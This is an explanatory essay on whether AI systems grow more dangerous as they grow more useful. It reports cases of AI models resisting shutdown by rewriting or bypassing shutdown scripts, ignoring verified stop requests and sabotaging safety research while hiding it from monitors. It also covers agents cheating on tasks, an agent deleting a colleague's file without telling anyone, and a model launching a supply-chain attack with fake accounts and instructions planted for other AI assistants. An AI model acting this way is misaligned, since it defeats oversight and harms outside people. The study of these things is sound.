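Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99, the chance of shutdown p is 1% per step, and C is the reward the agent gives up to fight shutdown. Not fighting is then worth about 50.25 steps of reward and fighting is worth 99 − C, so the agent would give up as much as 48.75 steps of reward to avoid shutdown. With γ = 0.9 and p = 10%, it would give up at most 3.74. With γ = 0.5, it would not fight even if C were zero and p were 50%.

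However, a commercial agent needs patience only until its job is done. Such an agent might value every remaining step of its job equally and nothing afterwards, and again face a 1% risk of being stopped at each step. With ten steps left, it expects 9.6 units of reward if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it spends a step disabling it. With 100 steps left, it expects 63 if it leaves the button alone and 99 if it disables it. Resistance therefore slightly lowers the agent's expected reward on the short job and greatly raises it on the long one, and customers would most like to hand over long jobs. This assumes that the agent cares only about reward and is certain to succeed in disabling the button.

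### Thorstad's reply

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that Thornley's theorem follows from its assumptions and doesn't dispute that some AI systems sometimes resist shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he examines the more specific claim that it is difficult to build a competent agent that would stop when asked, when carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe. An agent that finishes a spreadsheet after its user tells it to stop is not enough to establish this claim. Arguments that AI could destroy humanity depend on it, because otherwise people could switch off a dangerous system.

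He finds two gaps in the argument from instrumental convergence. First, an agent can have several goals. Self-preservation may help it fetch coffee but conflict with its goal of respecting what people want, so we need to know all its goals and how much weight each has. Second, an existential catastrophe would ruin many goals. To predict that an agent would resist shutdown in that situation, we must assume that it doesn't value human welfare or that something else outweighs it. Carlsmith and Soares do assume something like this, since both worry about systems with the wrong objectives. Much of the argument then depends on whether developers can give a system the right goals, which is a separate question from how competent it is.

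Thorstad begins his reply to the first theorem by distinguishing unconditional from conditional preferences. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it prefers eating the thing to not eating it, which is an unconditional preference. Given that its owner has told it to drop the thing, the dog prefers to drop it, and does. That is a conditional preference. The theorem covers only unconditional preferences, because Thornley's agent decides what to do about the button when nobody has asked it to shut down.

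A request to stop is evidence that carrying on may do harm, which gives an agent that cares about avoiding harm a reason to stop. The request also makes tampering with the shutdown button an act of disobedience. An agent that cares about people's wishes would then no longer be indifferent between tampering and leaving the button alone, so Thornley's sixth assumption would fail and the theorem would not apply.

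Thornley considered training an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button, but he doubts that anyone could rely on the result. Developers can penalise an agent for blocking the button, but it could also hide what it was doing, build a decoy button or make copies of itself that ignore the real one. Training might produce a list of separate aversions instead of a general one, or an aversion too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity. Thorstad answers that this matters only if the agent is already disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore pleas to stop. His dog is not perfectly obedient, but "he will not eat me". The comparison is a little generous to AI, since people have spent thousands of years breeding dogs to behave well around them.

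The point about evidence also has a weakness. It comes from research on assistance games, in which an AI tries to satisfy human preferences it is unsure about and treats people's actions as information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that even an AI with exactly the same goals as a rational human may do best by not deferring. In its example, an assistant has vetted some code for deleting files, and only the user knows which operating system the computer runs. On the older system, the user would refuse permission because some code would crash the machine and the user can't tell whether this code would. If the assistant has confirmed that its code won't cause a crash, it can do better by running it without asking. The more information an AI has that its user lacks, the less it learns from the user's objection. People pay for AI partly because it has information they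 lack, so this connects its value to its resistance, even when its goals are good.

Thorstad also rejects a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that would have produced the best behaviour in training. In an unfamiliar situation with one way to shut down and many ways to carry on, most of those goals favour carrying on. Thorstad replies that training teaches general concepts. Someone who has learned not to steal won't become likely to steal an albino snake merely because they have never seen one. He is right that the equal-likelihood assumption is implausible for current models, but good behaviour doesn't always carry over to unfamiliar situations. Gunter and colleagues proved, for two kinds of idealised agent, that a small change of setting causes only a limited loss of willingness to shut down. For agents that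 plan almost perfectly, the proof makes an exception for settings where the agent can "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but from which it can return.

### What models do when told to stop

In the best-known experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the models received a warning that running the command again would trigger a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered further problems, which some did by rewriting or bypassing the script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

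Clearer instructions made a large difference. When the user's message told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that the models should comply even if this interrupted the task still left Grok 4 at 67%. Its resistance fell to 2% when it was told that the instruction took priority over all others. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) note in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that most models resisted more when the same kind of instruction was in the system prompt than in the user's message, even though models are supposed to prioritize the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions.

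Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were confused about what they were supposed to do. They gave three leading models the strengthened instructions and explained that they could comply by requesting problems until the script ran. Resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. If the models had been trying to preserve themselves, that message should have made them resist more.

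Thorstad adds that the experiment involved one harmless task and that, after clearer instructions, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. He concludes that the experiment gives little reason to expect resistance in a catastrophe. That seems fair, but the high initial rates in the three most capable models are relevant to the less dramatic question of whether training a model to finish difficult work also makes it reluctant to leave work unfinished.

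Newer evidence comes from *ShutdownMod* (2026), by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley. They inserted stop requests into recordings of AI agents at work and had seven models continue from that point, in 63,000 tests. Each model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its real operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of cases on two sets of benchmark tasks, and in 1.4% of cases on recordings of real programmers' sessions.

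The failures were concentrated in the cheaper open models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 11.7% of cases on one benchmark, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and none for Anthropic's Fable 5. In this group, the more capable models were not more resistant to being stopped. The comparison is weak evidence about cause, because the companies also train their models differently for safety.

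Non-compliance on that benchmark was much higher without the signature check, at 47.5% for Qwen and 23.0% for Fable 5. Some of this may have been sensible caution. When the researchers planted fake stop requests in files that the models had to read, Fable 5 obeyed only one of 32, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26. But caution can't explain every failure, since some models confirmed from the signature that the request was genuine and carried on. In the programmers' sessions, 61% of failures came after a successful check. A common stated reason was that the task came first or was nearly finished. When Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was warned that its budget was running out and ordered to stop, it took this as a reason to finish faster.

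All of this is about Thornley's first requirement, that a system should stop when told. The tests gave models no chance to disable a shutdown button or talk the operator out of pressing it. A model's stated reasons also don't prove why it carried on.

### What it costs to make a system stoppable

One way around the second theorem is to build an agent that does not compare every pair of outcomes. Thornley (2025) proposes agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would prefer five facts to four if both runs lasted an hour, but would have no preference between a short run and a long one, whatever it achieved in each. It would therefore have no reason to delay its own shutdown. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained simple agents to behave like this in 2026. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button to make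 the run last longer. The researchers measured neutrality by how evenly an agent chose among the possible lengths:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) × log₂ Pr(l)

where Pr(l) is the probability of a run of length l. They measured usefulness by how many coins the agent collected compared with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad argues that this measure of usefulness hides a large safety tax. Suppose an agent can collect at most one coin in a short run and ten in a long run. An ordinary agent would extend the run and collect ten every time. A perfectly neutral agent picks each length half the time and averages 5.5 coins, yet it gets the maximum usefulness score because it does as well as possible in whichever run it chooses. If the long run offered 1,000 coins, the neutral agent would average 500.5. Cullen and colleagues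 acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

The number of coins lost can grow without limit, but it isn't clear that customers would lose much. The agent in the example loses coins because it was trained not to reliably postpone its own shutdown, and an operator who wanted a longer run could schedule one. The tax would be larger where keeping itself going is part of the agent's job, as with a warehouse robot that has to recharge its battery. Thorstad's example shows that the tax could be high but doesn't measure it on any work that people pay for.

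Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task, so that no amount of task success could justify evading it. In principle this has no downside until someone gives the instruction, but they concede that such a preference is hard to learn from data about human choices. Absolute priority would also make forged instructions more damaging, because anyone who could fake one could halt the work. Gemini's compliance with planted requests suggests that this risk already exists, and a reliable way to verify requests would reduce it. The legal scholar Perez writes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that engineers have made real progress on reducing resistance to shutdown but have no robust solution.

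### Logic or training?

An agent could be extremely competent and still care whether its operator wants it to continue. Usefulness therefore doesn't directly entail resistance to being stopped, and the claim that the valuable and dangerous capabilities are identical is too strong here. But Thornley's theorems show that a patient, discriminating agent won't be safe to stop by default. Developers have to add a property such as respect for requests or indifference to the length of a run, and that property has to hold up in untested situations.

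There is a better case that the same training produces both skill at pursuing goals and resistance to being stopped. Developers reward agents for finishing tasks, and the models that ignored stop requests often cited unfinished work. Developers could test this by training a series of models on longer and longer tasks, keeping their safety training the same, and measuring resistance at each stage. Comparing finished products from different companies can't test it, but does show that some of the most valuable models on sale will nearly always stop when they can confirm who is asking. Under those conditions, developers can suppress most of whatever tendency to resist their training creates. A much harder test would be a system that can disable its off-switch, has a long job ahead of it, and has better information than its operator.

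## Why general skill serves harmful tasks as well as useful ones

A system that always stops when its operator tells it to can still do great harm if the operator wants it to. The amount of harm depends on what the system can do, and companies have strong financial reasons to build systems that can do almost anything.

Training a leading model is expensive, while using it once more is cheap. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on training. If the model could do only one kind of task, sales for that task would have to bring back the whole billion. If it can do 10,000 kinds, each has to bring back only $100,000 on average. With F for the cost of training, k for the number of kinds of task and a for the cost of adapting the model to one of them,

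Cost per kind of task = F / k + a

A firm could instead build a specialist tool for one of these tasks for, say, $2 million. The general model is cheaper unless *a* exceeds $1.9 million, so the tool would need to be clearly better at the job.

Because general-purpose AI can do so many things, people also find uses for it that nobody planned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, cites an estimate that it could affect the tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. No developer could list all those tasks, let alone build a product for each. A customer who discovers that a chatbot can check a lease has found a new use at no cost to the company. Much of this potential is still unrealized, since reported use in the US ranges from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture.

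People who want to do harm also benefit when many customers share the cost of training a model. A criminal gang can't raise $1 billion to train a leading model, but it can pay to use one whose training other customers have already funded. Unplanned uses are also a problem, because a developer can't test for a dangerous use that nobody has thought of.

### How hacking skill came out of programming

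Skills carry over from useful work to harmful work because the two share many steps. A programmer fixing a bug reads unfamiliar code, guesses where it goes wrong, runs the program to check, and guesses again. Someone looking for a way to break into a system does much the same. So training a model to repair software also teaches it much of what an intruder needs to know.

The clearest case so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. To test it, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security flaw (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). The model read the code, formed guesses, ran the program to test them and wrote a report. A second copy of the model then judged whether the reported flaw was real and interesting.

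By their account, the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way to take over a machine remotely, left it running overnight, and had a working exploit in the morning.

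Carlini and colleagues describe these abilities as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" and say they did not explicitly train the model to have them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced restricted access to the model for selected organisations, gives the same explanation.

Only Anthropic knows exactly how it trained the model, so outsiders have to take some of this on trust. The word "explicitly" also doesn't rule out indirect training. A model that learns from vast amounts of public text and code will have read plenty about security, even if nobody set it hacking exercises. A controlled test would compare the hacking skills of two models trained identically except that one got far less programming practice, but this would be very expensive at this scale. The explanation is still plausible, and a company has little to gain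 from admitting that a dangerous skill appeared unintentionally.

### Finding flaws, fixing them and exploiting them

A maintainer fixing a software flaw and an attacker exploiting it both need to know where the program fails and what input makes it fail. One bug report can serve both, so an AI developer can't remove the ability to find flaws for attackers without also removing it for maintainers. For this skill, the value and the danger do seem to come from the same capability, though the developer can still choose who gets access to it.

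Writing an exploit takes the further skill of working out how to use a known flaw to make a program do something its owner forbids. In March 2026, Anthropic described its earlier model Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. When Carlini and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

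So for a while customers could buy much of the useful skill with little of the dangerous one. For exploits, this counts against the identity version but fits the common-cause version well, since the next round of general improvement added the dangerous skill.

Another of their tests shows the same unevenness. They ran the models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst crash at each from 1 (mildest) to 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in grades 1 and 2, one in grade 3 and none above that. Mythos Preview caused 595 in grades 1 and 2, roughly twice as many, along with a handful in grades 3 and 4 and ten in grade 5.

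One possible reason is that an exploit needs many steps to go right. If it takes ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, then

P(working exploit) = p^10

If a model completes each step of a ten-step task independently with probability p, its chance of completing the whole task is about 3% when p is 0.7 and about 60% when p is 0.95. A moderate improvement at each step can therefore take a model from hopeless at a harmful task to dangerous in one release. The same arithmetic applies to a ten-step bookkeeping job, so a model's economic value can also jump. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the ability of the model they tested to turn flaws into pieces of an attack and join them into a complete one.

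Exploits also have some defensive use, because a working one proves that a flaw is real and shows how serious it is. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the end. They compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security experts had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence. The danger lies in the transition, because attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to write a repair and get people to install it. When Carlini and colleagues published, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found.

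### How large the jump was

Some sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). On that trend, a model this good at writing exploits would have arrived around November 2026 anyway.

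OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of Mythos Preview. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because an early version of Mythos Preview scored close to GPT-5.5, and partly because several popular tests had become too easy to show a difference between them. The UK government's AI Security Institute also found that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models. In its tests, the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it access.

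The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so people were also searching much harder. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new one improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

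The jump was therefore clearest in the skill closest to attack. The model is still useful to defenders, since fewer false alarms save a lot of human time. But the result shows that value and danger can grow at different speeds even when they have the same cause.

### Biology

Developers say much the same about biology. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) says that the capabilities behind scientific progress, such as reasoning over biological data, also raise dual-use concerns. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery. Its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (June 2026) makes the same point about the capabilities that help scientists understand disease and develop treatments.

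Useful and harmful laboratory work can involve the same steps. A graduate student whose cell cultures keep dying may ask a model what went wrong, and someone trying to grow a dangerous microbe could have a similar problem. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that general-purpose systems can already give laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments relevant to biological and chemical weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI matches or beats experts on many tests of weapons-relevant biology knowledge, though how much this raises the real risk remains uncertain.

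Part of the uncertainty arises because a software attack can run entirely inside computers, while a biological one requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and suppliers may notice a suspicious order. Better advice removes only some of these obstacles. But the worst biological attack could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, so even a small increase in its probability matters.

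*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that broadly suppressing these capabilities could impede medicine, public health and research on defences. That would be a heavy safety tax, but its size depends on how broad the suppression has to be. A developer might be able to remove some narrow hazardous knowledge without losing much that a drug company would pay for.

### What test scores show across many models

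Hacking and biology are two cases, chosen partly because people worry about them. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked across many models whether hazardous knowledge rises with general ability, as part of examining which safety tests measure anything distinct from general ability.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the tests on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighting of the tests along which the models differ most. Each model's weighted total became its capability score:

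C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each z is the model's rescaled score on one test and each w is that test's weight. This single number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models.

Next, Ren and colleagues compared it with results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are harmless in themselves, but people who know the answers are more likely to have dangerous knowledge. Because the study was about safety, the researchers inverted the scores, so that a model with more correct answers got a lower safety score.

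Finally they calculated Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Take five invented models that rank the same for capability and hazardous knowledge, except that the top two swap places. Then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. Turning the hazard scores upside down makes it −0.9.

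The correlations with general capability were −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for hacking. Because the scores were inverted, the minus signs mean that more capable models had more hazardous knowledge. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, was much more weakly correlated with capability, at between −28% and −43%.

The best models in that study are now far out of date, but newer work finds a similar general factor in ordinary test scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found that one component explained about half the variation in a larger collection of scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 tests. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one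 factor explained 90% of the variation on five tests. Yet code generation and hard general knowledge were almost uncorrelated, at 0.04, so a strong general factor can evidently leave some pairs of skills unconnected.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is more useful here because 4 of its 12 tests approximate paid professional work or tool use. Its data come from the same leaderboard as the 156-model study, so the two studies are not independent. The first component accounted for 79% of the variation in scores across 96 versions of leading models. The paid-work tests did not form a separate factor. On average, a model's mean score on the other 11 tests predicted 77% of the variation in each paid-work score.

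Neither Zhu nor Ren and colleagues measured paid work and hazardous knowledge together. If two things each correlate with a third, at r₁ and r₂, the lowest possible correlation between them is

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

Zhu's 77% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88 between paid work and general ability. Combined with the 0.875 correlation between biology and general ability, this implies a correlation of at least about 0.54 between paid work and biology. The calculation is only illustrative, because the two studies used different models and different kinds of correlation. But it suggests that the weakest reading of the claim, that value and danger rise together in current systems, is probably right for hazardous knowledge.

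Differences in release date inflate figures like these. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, which reports a median correlation of 0.73 between tests, points out that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the first factor's share of the tests' common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the true drop could be zero.

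Comparing models from one developer removes some of the differences other than size. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's Llama-3 models on the biology part of the hazardous-knowledge test. Accuracy rose from about 55% for a model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to about 85% for one with 405 billion. Guessing would score 25% on these four-choice questions.

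### Could developers still separate the abilities?

Two abilities that are correlated across models may still be separable within a single model. Large supermarkets sell more kinds of cheese and more kitchen knives than small ones, but any of them could stop selling knives without giving up cheese. Whether hazardous knowledge can be removed as easily depends on what else a model loses with it.

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis gives two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on all sorts of tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers invest in improving each one because customers want many of them. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds. A small second component in the data slightly favours the contingent world. Models that scored high on it, mostly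 Claude models, did well on agent tasks and relatively badly on vision and mathematics, which suggests that a developer's priorities matter.

The contingent explanation does not easily account for hazardous knowledge, however. Hardly any legitimate customers ask for help with weapons, so developers have no commercial reason to develop that ability. Yet *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models released over 41 months and found that knowledge of hazardous chemistry and biology rose in all four model families. This knowledge most likely overlaps with things customers do want, such as help with drug discovery. So even if the link between value and danger is contingent, danger can come with value unless someone works to keep it out. How much work that takes depends on the skill, and the gap between fixing and exploiting in Opus 4.6 shows that the overlap can be partial.

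Refusals don't separate the abilities, because they leave the knowledge in place. Dombrowski and colleagues estimated how dangerous a model would be in practice as

Effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

where compliance is the share of dangerous requests that the model goes along with. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5%. After the researchers stripped out the safeguards, compliance rose to as much as 95%, while accuracy on the knowledge test barely changed. At 95% compliance, the estimate would be about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. With safeguards in place and 5% compliance, it would be about 0.03 and 0.04. Model size therefore matters much more once the safeguards are gone, which is a particular problem for models that anyone can download and alter.

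Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that even this estimate is only a proxy for harm, because a model that passes a multiple-choice test may still give poor advice on a dangerous project. Jin and colleagues measured models' knowledge, their resistance to persistent persuasion, and the usability of their harmful answers. The three measures correlated only weakly to moderately (0.33 to 0.56). Models with similar knowledge differed a lot in resistance, and those that resisted more didn't give less usable answers when they did comply. The study's AI judge gave higher scores than human experts did, by about 24 points out of 100 for resistance and 18 for usability, so the results are better for ranking models than for estimating how dangerous any one of them is. The tests also don't measure whether anyone could obtain the materials or make the instructions work in a laboratory.

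## Whether more competent systems fail less often but do more damage

A model's skills limit the harm it could do, but the harm it actually does also depends on how often it misbehaves. Developers report progress in making models misbehave less often. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released, on almost every measure, in the model's "system card", a document about the company's tests of the model. An aligned model reliably does what its developers and users intend and stays within the limits they set. But the company added that Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls this admission one of the most important sentences in the system card.

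Anthropic explained the apparent contradiction with an analogy to mountain guides. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire the experienced guide for harder climbs and follow them to more remote places. Those clients may be in more danger than the novice's, because the added risk can outweigh the extra care.

The system card applies this to AI in several ways. A more capable model can do more harm when it misunderstands a request or acts on a bad intention, especially if it is good at hacking. It also tends to use methods an ordinary user wouldn't think of, so a quick look at its work reveals less. And because it usually does well, people give it more access and watch it less closely. This last effect comes from how people respond to a good record, so it would apply even if the model's skills stopped improving.

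Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, examines a narrower danger. A model that writes much of an organisation's code might use its access to tamper with systems or research in a way that makes a later disaster more likely. The assessment leaves out misuse and honest mistakes. Anthropic judged this risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", partly because its staff used the model so widely and with less supervision. It gave no figure for the risk or the increase, so outsiders can't check whether the model's extra capability outweighed its better behaviour. Still, the admission is more credible because a company has little commercial reason to say its newest product is riskier than the last one.

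At least one measure got worse. Testers gave several models a half-finished attempt to undermine safety research and let them continue it. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for the older Opus 4.6. When it did so, it often acknowledged the sabotage in its private reasoning but presented the work as harmless in its output. The AI Security Institute found such a mismatch in 65% of these cases, compared with 5–8% for two older Claude models, and doesn't know the cause.

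Anthropic's risk assessment treats harm as something a model must first attempt and then succeed at:

r = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Better alignment makes a model try to evade its limits less often, but greater skill makes each attempt more likely to succeed. During training, Mythos Preview tried to get around limits on its internet access in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, or roughly one attempt in five. Suppose its successor tried half as often, but three in five of its attempts succeeded. Successful evasions would then rise from 0.01% to 0.015% of episodes.

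### Total harm and harm per dollar

To illustrate what the mountain-guide argument does and doesn't imply, suppose a firm replaces an old model with one that is ten times less likely to do harm on any given task, then gives it more tasks and harder ones.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated tasks (N) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Average value per task | $20 | $200 |
| Harm rate (r) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
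| Average loss per harmful act (L) | $100 | $5,000 |
| Total value | $20,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Total harm | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Harm per dollar of value | 5 cents | 2.5 cents |

Each model causes ten harmful incidents, because the new one does ten times as many tasks at a tenth of the harm rate. Total harm rises fiftyfold only because each incident does fifty times as much damage. Total harm would stay at $1,000 if the new model did harm only once in 50,000 tasks, which would require the harm rate to fall 500-fold instead of tenfold.

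The $50,000 supports the view that AI's danger grows with its usefulness, since better behaviour didn't keep up, while the halving of harm per dollar of work supports the view that AI is becoming safer. Which figure matters more depends partly on what the new work replaces. If people used to do the same $2 million of work and caused four cents of harm per dollar, the new model reduces the harm from $80,000 to $50,000. If nobody did the work before, the new model adds $49,000 of harm and nearly $2 million of value.

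Harm per dollar is a poor guide, though, when one loss could be far larger than the rest. Nine of the new model's ten harmful acts might cost $500 each and the tenth $45,500. Anyone who had seen only the nine smaller losses would estimate the average loss, L, at $500, a tenth of its true value. When losses are this uneven, early experience with a capable system will usually make it look safer than it is.

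The example also assumes that the harm rate falls as models improve. Measurements of how often real models misbehave only partly support this.

### How often agents cheat

The AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skill, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network without breaking certain rules. An AI monitor read the record of each run and flagged actions that were outside the task or against the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The differences between the three OpenAI models could be due to chance.

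AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and inferred that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models. But it warned that cheating could do more harm even at the same rate, because better models may find shortcuts that are more damaging and harder to detect. In one test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. A less skilled model would probably just have failed the task. The model didn't get in, and its attempt set off a security alert.

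The security start-up Gray Swan found much larger differences between models in December. The reward-hacking test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these tasks, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done.

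InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1% each, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%.

Some of the most capable models on sale are therefore among those that cheat least, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competence leads to cheating. Companies also differ in how hard they have worked to prevent cheating, so this doesn't show that competence reduces it. But it does suggest that if training for task success teaches models to cheat, developers can remove much of that behavior and still have a leading product.

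An average over 25 scenarios also leaves out information a buyer would want. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated one time in 25 in every scenario. The first would be much easier to manage, since a firm could keep it away from that kind of task. The score doesn't reflect severity either, since an agent that fools a scoring program and one that deletes a colleague's files both count as having cheated.

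### An attack on a real software project

In June 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The company rated the new model's alignment slightly below Mythos Preview's and about level with Opus 4.8's, and noted that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

In July, AISI gave Mythos 5 one of its hacking challenges. AISI wanted to see everything the model could do, so the model had internet access and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. On 28 July, security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving AISI's systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had taken unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

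The worst of these was a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the real target might later install. Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also planted hidden instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. AISI (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

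Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether the model had simply been mistaken about who the maintainer was. They took the record of the attack up to just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They then added evidence to the model's summary of its earlier work that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue with simulated tools. With about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually agreed, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was against the rules. With 16 edits, it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

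More intelligence would not obviously have prevented this, since the model could work out that the attack was wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues think it engaged in "motivated reasoning", probably because its training favoured finishing tasks. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was a planted character because the project contained a file of instructions for AI assistants, though plenty of real programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported carrying on. Reasoning like this can also mislead a monitor that reads it, because an attack on a simulated person looks harmless.

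The researchers then ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios of the same general kind, with another AI simulating the internet. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
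| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |

OpenAI's rate rose with each model, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported in September. Anthropic's rose steeply from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, then fell to almost zero. So capability alone doesn't determine this rate either.

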